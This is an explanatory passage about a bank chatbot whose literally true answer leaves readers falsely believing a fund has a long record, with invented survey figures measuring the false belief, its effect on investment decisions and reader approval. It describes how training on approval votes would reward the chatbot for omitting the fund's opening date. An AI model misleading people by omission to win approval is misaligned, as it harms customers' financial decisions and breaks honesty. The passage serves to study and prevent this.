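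2. Two groups of 1,000 readers see the original answer or the version with the opening date, and explain what they now believe about the fund. As before, 22% and 6% believe that it has a long record, so the difference is 16 points.
3. Three employees with access to the fund's records receive a list of beliefs that readers reported, without the answers that produced them. They mark each one as true, false or unsupported, and they mark the belief in a long record as false.
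4. Another 1,000 possible customers help to measure materiality. Half read that a fund has had no losing year in 20 years, and half that it has had none in two years. Suppose 300 of the first 500 would invest, but only 200 of the second 500. The belief changes the decision of about 20 people in 100, so it is material.

If the records do not settle a belief, the employees should see evidence for and against it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured how often the answers people accepted as correct were wrong. Explanations that gave both the merits and the flaws of an answer led to the fewest such mistakes of the kinds it compared.

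If the original answer gives 160 of 1,000 readers a false belief, and that belief changes one decision in five, about 32 readers would decide to invest because of it. The real number could be quite different, because people do not always do what they say in surveys, and those who misread the answer may differ from those who took part in the last step. The bank also has to defend the judgements it made at the start, including its view that people who skim the answer are reasonable. But the original answer exceeds the bank's limit by a wide margin, so the bank should use the version with the date.

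Now suppose the bank had just asked the same 2,000 readers whether they approved of the answer. These figures are invented too:

| Readers | Approve of the original answer | Approve of the version with the date |
|---|---|---|
| Believe the fund has a long record | 209 of 220 | 57 of 60 |
| Do not believe this | 624 of 780 | 658 of 940 |
| All | 833 of 1,000 (83%) | 715 of 1,000 (72%) |

The original wins by nearly 12 points. Readers who think the fund has survived for decades are pleased with the reply, and some of the others find "never had a losing year" more reassuring than a mention of two years. Real people may react differently, but participants in Naveed and Fain's study were also less satisfied with the most accurate version of a chatbot.

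Asking the readers to vote on accuracy instead would not solve the problem. Both answers are true, so a careful reader who looked up the fund's results should approve of both. If the bank trained its chatbot on the approval votes, it would reward the chatbot for leaving out the date.
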